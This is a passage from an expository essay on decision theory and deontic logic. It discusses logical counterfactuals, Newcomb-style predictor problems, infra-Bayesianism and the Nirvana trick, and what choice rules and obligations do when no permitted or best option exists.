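Provable implication always has the first two properties, but not always the third. By analogy, suppose we know that Ann will go to a party if and only if Bob does, but not whether either will. "It is Friday" and "Bob goes" together imply "Ann goes", and "It is Friday" and "Ann goes" together imply "Bob goes", but "It is Friday" alone implies neither. For reversibility to hold in such a case, x must at least imply "y or w". Galles and Pearl's models avoid the problem because their equations always have exactly one solution.

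This failure may not be a defect. If two programs each cooperate exactly when the other does, that condition alone doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

A bigger problem is that spurious counterfactuals pass the test. If PA disproves x, then PA proves that x implies every sentence, and all three properties hold trivially. In a causal model, each variable has exactly one value after surgery, so taking the ten cannot pay both 0 and 10. The translation into arithmetic loses this requirement because it treats "the payoff is 0" and "the payoff is 10" as separate sentences. Restoring the requirement would show that something was wrong with the spurious payoffs, but not which payoff was right.

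### Avoiding impossible suppositions

Some writers think an agent never needs to suppose anything impossible. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) argues that a complete description of an agent and its environment allows only one act, so there is no decision to analyse unless one forgets some of the details. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can forget everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Every p from 0 to 1 describes a possible agent, whose expected payoff is 10 − 5p, so the agent can work out that the best p is 0 without contradiction or exploration.

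Leong objects to functional decision theory's question because a function that returns a cannot return b. Leong proposes imagining a different function that returns b but otherwise resembles the original, and substituting it wherever the original affects the world. Leong calls proof-based methods such as the chicken rule "tricks that allow us to act as though we've forgotten without forgetting".

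Deciding what to forget can be hard. In one of Leong's examples, taking one box leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while taking both leads to a later choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it can't tell what taking both boxes is worth, because it might later choose nothing instead of the $10 million. Leong solves this by evaluating a plan that covers all three choices, but doesn't specify how closely the substitute function must resemble the original. The same act could have different payoffs depending on how close the resemblance must be.

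Jessica Taylor, in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, considers a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes act X. Later it simulates A and confirms that A returns X. It then asks what would have happened if it had taken Y. One possible answer is that there is no fact about this. Before acting, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could compare its options with material conditionals. Afterwards, every material conditional that starts with "if the robot took Y" is vacuously true. Taylor objects that whether an act was a good choice then depends on how much the person judging it knows.

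Taylor prefers a second answer, that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This supposition is consistent, even with a proof that A returns X, so the robot can evaluate Y without a chicken rule. But what the robot sees when it reads its code now depends on what it does afterwards, contrary to the usual view that observations don't depend on later acts.

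A commenter objected that worlds where the robot has different code may also differ from ours in other ways. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that would go right despite this experience. Such programs might be most common in worlds where this game is very rare and going right usually gives 100. The robot would then go right for a reward that exists only in those worlds. Taylor replied that it would be even stranger for a reward-maximising program to go right when left is obviously better, so if the robot went right, it would be more reasonable to conclude that it was not such a program. Taylor compared this to the smoking lesion problem.

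The smallest change to A would add a special case that returns Y in this one situation. That would keep the imagined world close to ours, but Taylor calls such changes "stupid" and accepts that a troll could punish an agent for them. The post gives no general rule for choosing B. Taylor thinks finding one is more likely than finding a theory of logically incoherent worlds, because the alternative programs are at least consistent. But if the code depends on the policy, a robot whose policy is to take Y when it sees code A will never see code A.

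## Observations and environments that cannot occur

Taylor's robot never sees code A because of what the robot would do if it saw the code. A perfect predictor can put any agent in this position. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in a desert. A driver can perfectly predict whether the traveller would pay for a lift once they reached town, and will take him if and only if he would. The traveller's utility is −1,000,000 if he is left in the desert and −50 if he pays.

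Once he is in town, the traveller is safe and gains nothing by paying. But a traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason never gets to town, so most people who discuss the problem on LessWrong think he should pay. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out that it is surprisingly hard to say what the driver predicts. If the traveller never pays, "he is in town" contradicts the description of the problem. A contradiction implies everything, so "if he is in town, he pays" and "if he is in town, he doesn't pay" are both true. A driver who relied on such conditionals could justify either prediction.

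### Asking about an input

One response is to let the driver make mistakes. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and gives everyone a lift when he draws a 1. Travellers who never pay then sometimes reach town, and even when he draws 120, it makes sense to ask what they would have done if he had drawn a 1. But this changes the problem, as trembles do in game theory, and a traveller might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one.

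*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* proposes asking how a program responds to an input instead of what it would do in a situation. The program receives a list of observations and returns an act. The list "I was in the desert, and now I am in town" is only data, so the driver can run the program on it even if the program could never be in town. A program that never pays returns "don't pay", so the driver leaves it behind.

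In the post's formal version, one procedure turns the observations into a number that labels a description of the world, and the decision program then turns that number into an act. The version uses a number because there is no consistent description of a non-payer in town for the program to reason from. The program can still take the number as input and return an act, so a commitment about an impossible situation is an ordinary fact about what the program outputs.

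Updateless decision theory already works this way, as the post's author later noticed and the Alignment Forum's entry *Perfect Predictor* says. An updateless agent's policy covers even sequences of observations that the agent will never receive. The policy "pay in town" leads to −50, and "don't pay in town" leads to −1,000,000. An agent with the second policy never carries out its instruction for town, but the driver reads that instruction, so it affects the outcome.

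This method handles impossible observations but not impossible acts. If the agent is a fixed program, supposing that it has a different policy is still a counterpossible. The method also helps little with questions such as "What if the thousandth digit of pi were even?" A program can be given "the thousandth digit of pi is even" as an input, but this doesn't determine what a good program should do with it.

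### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty if the agent can see into the boxes. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects that the agent would take only B after seeing that B is full. Otherwise, it leaves B empty.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* reports the view that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. An agent that sees the million is already certain of it, so taking only B is no longer evidence of anything useful. Agents that follow either theory therefore find B empty. The post considers whether an evidential agent could commit to taking only B. The agent would have to understand the whole problem and have a chance to commit before seeing the boxes.

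In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full never sees B full. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* identifies two consistent cases. Either the agent sees B full and takes only B, or it sees B empty and takes any action, because the predictor makes no prediction about what it does when B is empty. The first case is clearly better, and an updateless agent reaches it by choosing a policy of taking only B when B is full.

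All this assumes that the agent has a correct model of the predictor, but a predictor that can simulate the agent is normally too complicated for the agent to simulate. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of partial hypotheses mentioned in the Troll Bridge discussion, is an attempt to reason about such a predictor without a full model of it.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel and explained it in an interview with Filan (2021). An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything that might happen. The usual guarantees that the agent will learn depend on one of these hypotheses being exactly right. An agent can only work with hypotheses that are simple enough for it to compute, so in effect it is certain that the world is that simple. Kosoy argues that the real world is more complex than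 that, partly because it contains the agent.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. For a single yes-or-no event, the set might contain every probability from 0.3 to 0.45. For an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, it might contain every distribution under which all the even-numbered digits are zero. This hypothesis does not constrain the odd-numbered digits, which may follow a pattern that no program could compute.

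To value a policy under one hypothesis, the agent takes the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it:

value of π = min E[U | π, e], for e in the hypothesis,

where π is the policy, U is the utility and e is one way the world might be. If the agent has several hypotheses, it averages these minimums, weighted by how probable it considers each hypothesis. It then chooses the policy with the highest result.

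This pessimism makes guarantees possible. If the true distribution is in the set, the policy yields, on average, at least the value the theory assigns it, whatever happens in the parts of the world that the hypothesis leaves open.

### The Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, an agent that can't model the predictor can treat both predictions as possible. Its hypothesis then contains two environments. In one, the predictor has written down "one box" and filled the closed box. In the other, it has written down "both" and left the closed box empty.

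| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By the worst-case rule, the agent takes both. But the 0 and the 1,001,000 belong to cases in which the predictor is wrong, and it is never wrong. The Nirvana trick gives the agent an infinite reward in those cases:

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both | Worst case |
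|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 1,000,000 | +∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | +∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent now takes only the closed box. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent ignores the cases where the prediction is wrong and compares the two that can occur.

Kosoy conceded to Filan that the infinite reward "sounds weird at first", but argued that it agrees with everything the agent will ever observe. If the predictor is never wrong, the statement "Whenever the predictor is wrong, the agent gets an infinite reward" is vacuously true.

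The right sign for the infinity depends on how the agent ranks policies. An agent that ranked them by their best case would need minus infinity for a wrong prediction. It would then value taking only the closed box at 1,000,000 and taking both at 1,000, as the worst-case agent does. With the opposite sign, neither agent can choose. For example, a worst-case agent that expected minus infinity after a wrong prediction would value every policy at minus infinity, because it could never rule out a wrong prediction.

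Kosoy and Appel first introduced the infinite reward ad hoc and later found a reason for it. Under some hypotheses, the world cannot continue after a wrong prediction. The set of distributions over what happens next is then empty, and its least value is plus infinity by default. The commuter chose the ferry because of the same default, but Kosoy and Appel use it deliberately, to exclude impossible combinations of a policy and a prediction.

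If a policy contradicted the prediction in every environment in the set, its value would be plus infinity and the agent would choose it. The theory therefore requires each hypothesis to include, for every policy, at least one environment that avoids the infinite reward. The theory's developers regard modal UDT, which also gives contradictory acts the best possible value, as a special case of their framework.

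### False predictions that the agent cannot expose

The trick fails in the version with transparent boxes. The predictor's only prediction is about what the agent does on seeing B full, and the agent has four policies:

| If B is empty, take | If B is full, take | Prediction: B only (B is full) | Prediction: both (B is empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | B only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
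| B only | both | +∞ | 0 | 0 |
| both | B only | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| both | both | +∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The policy in the third row would earn 1,000,000 and the one in the fourth row 1,000, but the agent values them equally. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves B empty. The agent then never sees B full, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong, and no infinite reward removes this case.

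Adding a little noise solves the problem. Suppose that B is full 1% of the time whatever the prediction. An agent with the policy in the third row then has a 1% chance of exposing a false prediction, and 1% of an infinite reward is still infinite. A false prediction therefore can't be the worst case, so the worst case is the true prediction, which yields 1,000,000. An agent that always takes both boxes has a worst-case expected reward of only 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000, or 11,000. In versions of the theory where utility has an upper limit, the best possible utility replaces the infinite reward. That finite reward doesn't always exclude a false prediction if the chance of exposing it is tiny or lies far in the future.

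The problem violates a condition that Kosoy calls pseudocausality, which requires that the agent's choices in a situation with probability zero have no effect on what happens. Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver violates it too. If the driver wrongly expects a traveller not to pay, the traveller stays in the desert and cannot prove the driver wrong. Paying and not paying therefore both have a worst case of −1,000,000, and the theory gives the traveller no reason to pay. If the driver gives a lift regardless of the prediction once in 10,000 times, the worst case is −50 for a traveller who would pay and −999,900 for one who would not.

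Not every plan for an impossible observation causes problems. Suppose the predictor instead fills B if it expects the agent to take only B on seeing B *empty*. The agent can plan to take only B if B is empty and both boxes if B is full. If the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes on seeing B empty, it would leave B empty, and the agent would then prove the prediction wrong by taking only B. The agent's plan therefore rules out the case where B is empty, so in the worst case B is full and the agent collects 1,001,000.

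The agent's plan to take only the empty box would make a bad situation slightly worse, and this prevents the situation from arising. The traveller's plan to pay in town also makes a situation slightly worse, but that situation is a good one, and the plan allows it to arise. A false prediction can keep the traveller out of the good situation, but the agent can still face the empty box if the prediction is false.

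Kosoy described two ways to extend the theory to the cases that fail, and called both "a little hacky". One assigns an infinitesimal probability to a situation that never occurs, so that even an infinitesimal chance of the infinite reward keeps a false prediction from being the worst case. This makes the mathematics much more complicated.

The other approach makes the agent explore. A biased coin occasionally reverses the act the agent intends. The predictor has to guess the intention before the coin lands, but fills box B according to the act it expects after the coin lands. Suppose it wrongly guesses that the agent intends to take both boxes. When the coin reverses the intention, the predictor expects the agent to take only B, so it fills B. The agent sees B full and intends to take only B, which contradicts the guess and triggers the infinite reward. The agent therefore plans as if the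 predictor guesses correctly, and loses a little whenever the coin makes it do the wrong thing.

### Whether the trick contributes anything

Critics object that the theorist must already know which combinations of act and prediction are impossible. He gives those combinations an infinite value and then applies a rule that ignores infinite values. He could have crossed them out by hand and compared 1,000,000 with 1,000 directly. On this view, the failure with transparent boxes is not an edge case, because it shows that the trick excludes only what the theorist has marked for exclusion.

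Another reader thought the trick merely disguises an evidential agent that assigns wrong predictions a probability of zero. A defender of the theory agreed that the two behave alike in Newcomb's problem, but pointed to counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, but an evidential agent that has seen heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay.

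An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update keeps a record of the outcomes that an observation has ruled out. After heads, the hypothesis still contains two environments:

- In the environment where the predictor expects the agent to pay, tails would have brought $1,000,000. The agent carries this forward as a fixed sum of $500,000, which is the amount times its probability. Paying is worth 500,000 − 50, and refusing would contradict the prediction and bring the infinite reward.
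- In the environment where the predictor expects a refusal, the fixed sum is zero. Refusing is worth 0, and paying would bring the infinite reward.

The worst case is therefore 499,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as before the toss. The drawback is that the agent can't update on an observation alone, because it also has to know its utilities and what it would have done if it had observed something else.

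Even so, the objection seems right about any problem that the agent faces only once, with a hypothesis supplied by the theorist. Kosoy answers that such problems are the wrong test. Causal and evidential decision theory, as philosophers usually present them, assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She wants to know what an agent learns to do when it faces the same problem repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learner eventually takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't reach the best reward in every game with a predictor. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal and the agent's hypotheses include the right one.

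The guarantee applies separately to each hypothesis that the world satisfies, provided the agent can learn them. The agent therefore eventually does at least as well as it would under the guarantee for the most favourable one, which here implies an infinite reward. A hypothesis on which wrong predictions lead to disaster fits the observations equally well, since there are no wrong predictions, but it implies a lower reward and so doesn't weaken the guarantee.

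Kosoy leans towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed at problems that aren't pseudocausal. A learning agent that observes something a hypothesis rules out has to discard that hypothesis and rely on the others. To succeed with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, it would have to keep following a plan based on a hypothesis that its observations had just refuted. She therefore proposes making pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair decision problem. A critic replied that he expected learning agents to overcome this difficulty. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible, but she did not offer a proof.

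She later qualified her position. An agent using infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, does take only the full box in a natural repeated version of the transparent problem. It departs from updateless decision theory in stranger cases, such as one in which the agent sees a light, presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem. The light is always red, but the predictor fills the box only if, for at least one of the buttons, the agent would take one box after seeing a green light and pressing that button. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green, and takes both after red. The infra-Bayesian physicalist agent might take both in either case. If it remembered a green light, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong, and would see no reason to take only one box.

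The theory also limits how much an agent's policy in the distant future can affect the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it allows a predictor that fills the box if it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It excludes a predictor that requires this in every future round, because a change of policy in the remote future would then make a large difference today. The proof that a best policy exists depends on this restriction.

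### Probabilities that sum to less than one

Later versions of the theory replace the infinite reward with contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. An impossible continuation gets no probability, and the probability it would have had is not given to other outcomes. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses sets of contributions to describe both forms of Newcomb's problem, a noisy transparent version and counterfactual mugging, each as a problem the agent faces repeatedly.

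Whether missing probability helps the agent depends on how the agent scores outcomes. Suppose it measures loss as the shortfall from $1,001,000 and chooses the policy whose greatest expected loss is smallest. In the original Newcomb's problem, taking the closed box loses $1,000 if the predictor expected it, and taking both boxes loses $1,000,000 if the predictor expected that. A wrong prediction has a total probability of zero, so it adds no expected loss and is never the worst case. The agent therefore takes the closed box, and no infinity appears in the calculation. If the agent counted dollars gained instead, a wrong prediction would give an expected gain of $0, the worst case for both policies.

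This is close to the critic's suggestion of crossing out the impossible cases. It removes the odd infinite reward, but the hypothesis still has to specify which continuations are impossible.

### A working infra-Bayesian agent

For years, work on infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical. A tentative blog post, *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, complained that leading researchers were "bizarrely uninterested in actual implementational details". In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. It handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which one choice doesn't change the situation for the next.

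The sets of distributions in the theory are infinite, but the agent stores only their corners, just as a cube can be described by its eight vertices. Each corner consists of a weighted probability distribution and a constant, which records the value of outcomes that the agent's observations have ruled out. The update never creates new corners, so the list stays finite.

Aryal and colleagues first checked that an agent with a single corner behaves like a Bayesian one. In four two-armed bandit environments, where an agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, the two agents' results were identical.

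In the next test, machine 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change both probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls machine 2, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some choose machine 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose machine 2. They add that their agent would keep pulling machine 2 even if machine 1 repeatedly paid more, since an adversary might be setting a trap.

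A third test included actual traps. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also occasionally deducts 1,000. The reported figures are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls. Regret is the expected shortfall relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

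| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk, but no better than one that is right. Thompson sampling hardly helped the mistaken Bayesian agent, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. The bottom two rows show how much reward the infra-Bayesian agent loses by being cautious. In a safe world, each pull of the worse machine loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling it 99 times out of 100. The agent almost never tries the better machine, so it collects little evidence that the machine is safe.

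In the test with Newcomb's problem, the open box contains $1 and the closed box contains either $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). These are equal when α is 0.55. The agent always chose the better policy, taking one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in several other problems with predictors, some of which require the agent to randomise.

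This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent also did not use the Nirvana trick, because its beliefs about the prediction depended directly on its policy. Any agent that maximised expected money with the same beliefs would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore does not test Kosoy's claim that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn the right policy from repeated encounters with a predictor. It also does not include transparent boxes, where the prediction concerns an observation that the agent may never make. Aryal and colleagues list larger sets of hypotheses and decisions with several steps as future work.

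## Empty option sets and options without a best

The theories discussed so far start with a list of acts and fail because the model contains no situation in which the agent takes one of them. The list itself can also be empty, since a choice rule often compares only the acts that satisfy certain constraints, and those constraints can exclude every act. A similar problem arises when many acts are available but each is worse than some other act.

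### Constraints that exclude every act

A hospital robot has to get a blood sample to the laboratory. It can take the lift, which takes 4 minutes, use the ramp, which takes 15, or wait for a porter, who will deliver the sample in an hour. Each minute counts as −1. The hospital has two rules: samples must arrive within 10 minutes, and robots must keep out of the lift, which is for patients. Taking the lift breaks the second rule, and the other two options break the first.

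If a robot has no permitted acts, the rule "choose the best permitted act" selects no act. But a safety check that requires every permitted act to be harmless still passes, because there are no permitted acts that could fail it. The robot's behavior then depends on how its programmer handled the empty set.

| Convention | Result |
|---|---|
| Report that there is no solution | no act, so the robot stays where it is |
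| Start with the first act on the list, and replace it only with a better permitted act | the lift, if it is first on the list |
| Subtract infinity for each broken rule | a three-way tie, which the order of the list may settle |
| Subtract 20 for each broken rule | the lift, at −24 against −35 and −80 |
| Subtract 20 for lateness and 50 for using the lift | the ramp, at −35 against −54 and −80 |
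| Drop the deadline | the ramp |
| Drop the rule about the lift | the lift |

In the top row, the planner gives no answer, but the robot still does something, because staying put is one of the three acts. Staying put also misses the deadline by the widest margin. The convention in the row below is easy to adopt by mistake, because the program returns a forbidden act without marking it as forbidden.

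### Obligation without an ideal world

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a version of this problem. In the standard theory, a world is ideal if nothing in it breaks a norm. Something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and permitted if it is true in at least one. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* points out that if there are no ideal worlds, everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted. The hospital's two rules leave no ideal world, so the robot ought to use the lift, ought to keep out of the lift and ought to sing, but is not permitted to do any of these things.

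Axiom D rules this out:

OA → PA.

The axiom that whatever is obligatory (O) is also permitted (P) amounts to assuming that there is always at least one ideal world, so all the norms can be satisfied together.

Even with this axiom, some obligations are empty. "It rains or it doesn't" is true in every world, so it is true in every ideal one and counts as obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Necessity of Obligations Problem* objects that presumably nothing was obligatory before rational agents existed.

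Moral dilemmas are a more serious objection to axiom D. *Modal Catapults and the Limits of Modal Logic* (Šuster 2024) discusses Bad Bart, who is bent on murdering someone we can call Clara. Only Bart's death can stop him.

1. Clara ought to live.
2. Bart ought to live.
3. Necessarily, if Clara lives, Bart does not.
4. Whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory. So Bart ought not to live.
5. By axiom D, Bart's not living is then permitted, which means that it is not the case that Bart ought to live. This contradicts line 2.

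Giving up axiom D is not enough to allow for dilemmas in standard deontic logic, because a single dilemma would still make every act obligatory. In this logic, whatever follows from several obligations together is also obligatory, and everything follows from "Bart lives" and "Bart does not live".

One reply is that the obligations in a dilemma are only *prima facie*, meaning that other obligations can override them. If someone promises to cook dinner and their child then has an accident, they ought, all things considered, to go to the hospital. This reply works well when one obligation is clearly weightier. It is less convincing for Clara and Bart if their claims to life are equal, and Šuster thinks real moral conflicts are inevitable.

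Šuster prefers a repair by the logician Lou Goble, in which an obligation extends to its consequences only if the obligatory thing is also permitted. Line 4 then needs the extra premise that Clara may live, which is in doubt if Bart ought to live too. The restriction also prevents the explosion, provided that contradictions are never permitted. The resulting logic is weaker, since one must check for conflicts before drawing a conclusion from an obligation.

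Another reply replaces ideal worlds with the best available ones. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that a passer-by ought to help the victim of a robbery, although in an ideal world there would have been no robbery. *Deontic Logic* therefore ranks worlds and defines an obligation as what is true in the best worlds that are still open. This helps the robot, because a world where it breaks one rule can rank above a world where it breaks another. But axiom D now depends on the assumption that at least one open world is best.

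Ranking also doesn't help if the circumstances are impossible. Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, asks what ought to be the case given that 0 = 1, and answers, "The mind boggles." He makes nothing obligatory and everything permitted, while other logicians make everything obligatory and nothing permitted. The choice matters little for logic, since one can define either kind of obligation in terms of the other, but it would matter for a robot that treats "permitted" as clearance to act.

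### Options that improve for ever

In 1983 John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever and asked when its owner should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. Whatever year the owner picks, a later one would have been better, but if she always waits, she never drinks the wine. *The Number Choosing Game* is simpler: you name any finite number and receive that much utility.

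An agent can have options without having a best one. Muñoz's *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation* describes a dial with settings from 0 to 1. Either end causes a disaster, and in between, higher settings are better. No setting is best, so the rule "do what all the best options have in common" becomes vacuous. It is vacuously true that all the best settings are above 0.9, and also that all the best settings are exactly 0. The rule "pick the best" also fails, because it cannot rule out even the two disasters.

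Lewis defines obligation without mentioning best worlds. Given B, A ought to be true if some world where A and B are both true is better than every world where B is true and A is false. On the dial, 0.5 is better than both ends, so one ought to avoid the ends. Since 0.95 is better than 1 and every setting up to 0.9, one also ought to go above 0.9. But one is not obliged to choose exactly 0.95, because 0.96 is better.

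If the ranking compares every pair of worlds, this definition satisfies axiom D, because when some world with A beats every world without it, no world without A can beat every world with it. But one ought to set the dial below 1, and for each number below 1, one ought to set it higher than that number. Any finite list of these obligations can be satisfied, but no setting satisfies all of them. Lewis gives an example with the same structure, in which the full story of how things ought to be is impossible.

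Many logicians and linguists avoid such cases with the limit assumption, which is roughly that worlds do not get better and better without end. *The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann 2017) says its purpose is to guarantee that the simple definition of necessity, as truth in all the best worlds, gives the same answers as a more complicated one that doesn't presuppose best worlds. Kaufmann shows that the most common version, which requires only that some best world exist, is too weak for the theory most linguists use, in which some worlds are not comparable.

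Suppose the owner of Pollock's wine could also give the bottle away, and that this is neither better nor worse than drinking it in any particular year. Giving it away is then the only option that nothing beats, so the simple definition makes it obligatory just because there is no best year for drinking. A stronger assumption, that for every option some unbeaten option is at least as good, excludes this case. In *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Parent distinguishes "best" in the sense of unbeaten from "best" in the sense of at least as good as everything else. In the second sense, the owner still has no best option.

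Incomparable worlds also allow dilemmas. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, studies logics that don't require a best world. If the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds, the result is standard deontic logic, including axiom D. Without those conditions, the logic allows obligations to conflict.

### Stopping at good enough

None of this settles when the owner should open the bottle. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker discusses a genie who offers any degree of well-being you like, with no maximum. Roy Sorensen holds that every choice is then irrational, because a better one was available. Pollock, Michael Slote and David Schmidtz think you can rationally choose some arbitrarily high degree. *The Number Choosing Game* is closer to Sorensen's view, arguing that someone who names x + 1 is more rational than someone who names x, so nobody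 can be perfectly rational.

Settling for a high number resembles satisficing, or choosing what is good enough. Tucker reserves the term for someone who aims only at having enough and turns down more for no further reason. The genie's client wants as much as possible and settles for a high number only because there is no highest one. Tucker finds settling for this reason much easier to defend than satisficing.

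Accepting any option that meets a threshold lets the agent choose, but someone still has to set the threshold. If it is higher than anything the agent can get, the set of acceptable options is empty again. On Muñoz's dial, for example, if the value of each setting strictly between 0 and 1 equals its number, a threshold of 1 excludes them all.

There may not be a least acceptable option either. Another of Muñoz's dials can be set to any number x above 0, up to 1. You then suffer x days of serious pain and spare a stranger 2x days of worse pain. You may choose any setting, but there is no lowest one. This is awkward for the view that a generous act goes beyond the moral minimum, meaning the least good you are permitted to do. Here there is no minimum to go beyond, so no setting would count as generous, though Muñoz thinks they all are.

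Ordinary planning can also lack a best option. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivery to office 1 is worth 10 and delivery to office 2 is worth 8. If recharging the battery is worth another 5, delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which is better than only delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is better still, at 15, but adding another chore to the plan for office 2 can raise its value above that. A rule that accepts a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value will therefore reject almost every plan. With finitely many chores the series would end, but only in a plan for everything the robot will ever do. Pollock proposes replacing the search for an optimal plan with what he calls locally global planning, in which the robot makes many small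 plans and considers how each affects the plans it has already adopted.

### Acts that the agent only believes she can perform

The examples so far took the list of acts for granted. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers an agent who believes that she can do A or B, when in fact she can do A or C. Both B and C would be better than A. In decision theory, B shouldn't count as the right choice, because she can't do it, and neither should C, because she doesn't know that she can. If an option must be an act that she can do and knows she can do, A is her only option, so it is automatically her best option even though it is the worst of the three acts. If she could in fact do only C or D, but still believed that she could do A or B, she would have no options.

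The description of an act matters too. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a berry is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If "eat a blueberry" is on her list of options, its expected utility leaves out the danger, since she is very unlikely to be poisoned given that she eats a blueberry.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, identifies a person's options at a given moment with the decisions she can make then. She can decide to ford a river even if the current turns out to be too strong. Hedden wants a person's options to depend only on what is in her mind, so that she can know what they are. But Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that two plausible conditions together leave everyone without options. The first is that people must be able to take their options, and the second is that two people in exactly the same mental state must have the same options.

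1. For any person at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state whom an unseen bus is about to kill.
2. The second person has no time to do anything, even to make a decision, and so has no options.
3. Since the two are in the same mental state, the first person has no options either.

Koon gives up the condition about mental states, so people can be wrong about their options. Hedden had tried to keep the condition by exempting people from the demands of rationality when something would block the decision that looks best to them. Koon objects with the case of a gambler choosing between investing his savings, buying lottery tickets and jumping into a woodchipper. An imp would stop him from deciding to invest, but he would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

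Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's options are labels for its motor commands, and a label alone implies nothing about the world. The robot learns what tends to follow each command. For example, it might learn that after one command it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. Similarly, the agent who wrongly believes that she can do B would choose the internal command she expects to bring about B. She can issue that command, even though B will not follow.

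Schwarz has to set aside cases in which something blocks the decision itself. Suppose an agent suspects that a demon will strike her down if he sees that she is about to decide to turn left. If she completes the decision, there was no demon, because he would have struck before she could decide. The probability of being struck, given that decision, is therefore zero, so under the theory she has no reason against turning left.

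### Guards and what they cost

A designer can add a default act, such as stopping and calling for help, to every option set and exempt it from the constraints, so that the rule always has an option to return. But the default has to be acceptable everywhere, and stopping is fine in a corridor but not in front of a fire door. A default that works can also hide the conflict between the hospital's rules for years. It doesn't help in the wine example, because that option set was never empty.

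Another safeguard is to prove that some act satisfies the constraints before looking for the best one. For the hospital robot, this takes at most six checks. For plans with twenty steps and three choices at each step, a simple search must check about 3.5 billion candidates in the worst case. The designer also needs to know that a best act exists. A finite list with a complete ranking guarantees this, but an infinite list needs a separate argument. The robot also needs a fallback act in case the proof fails.

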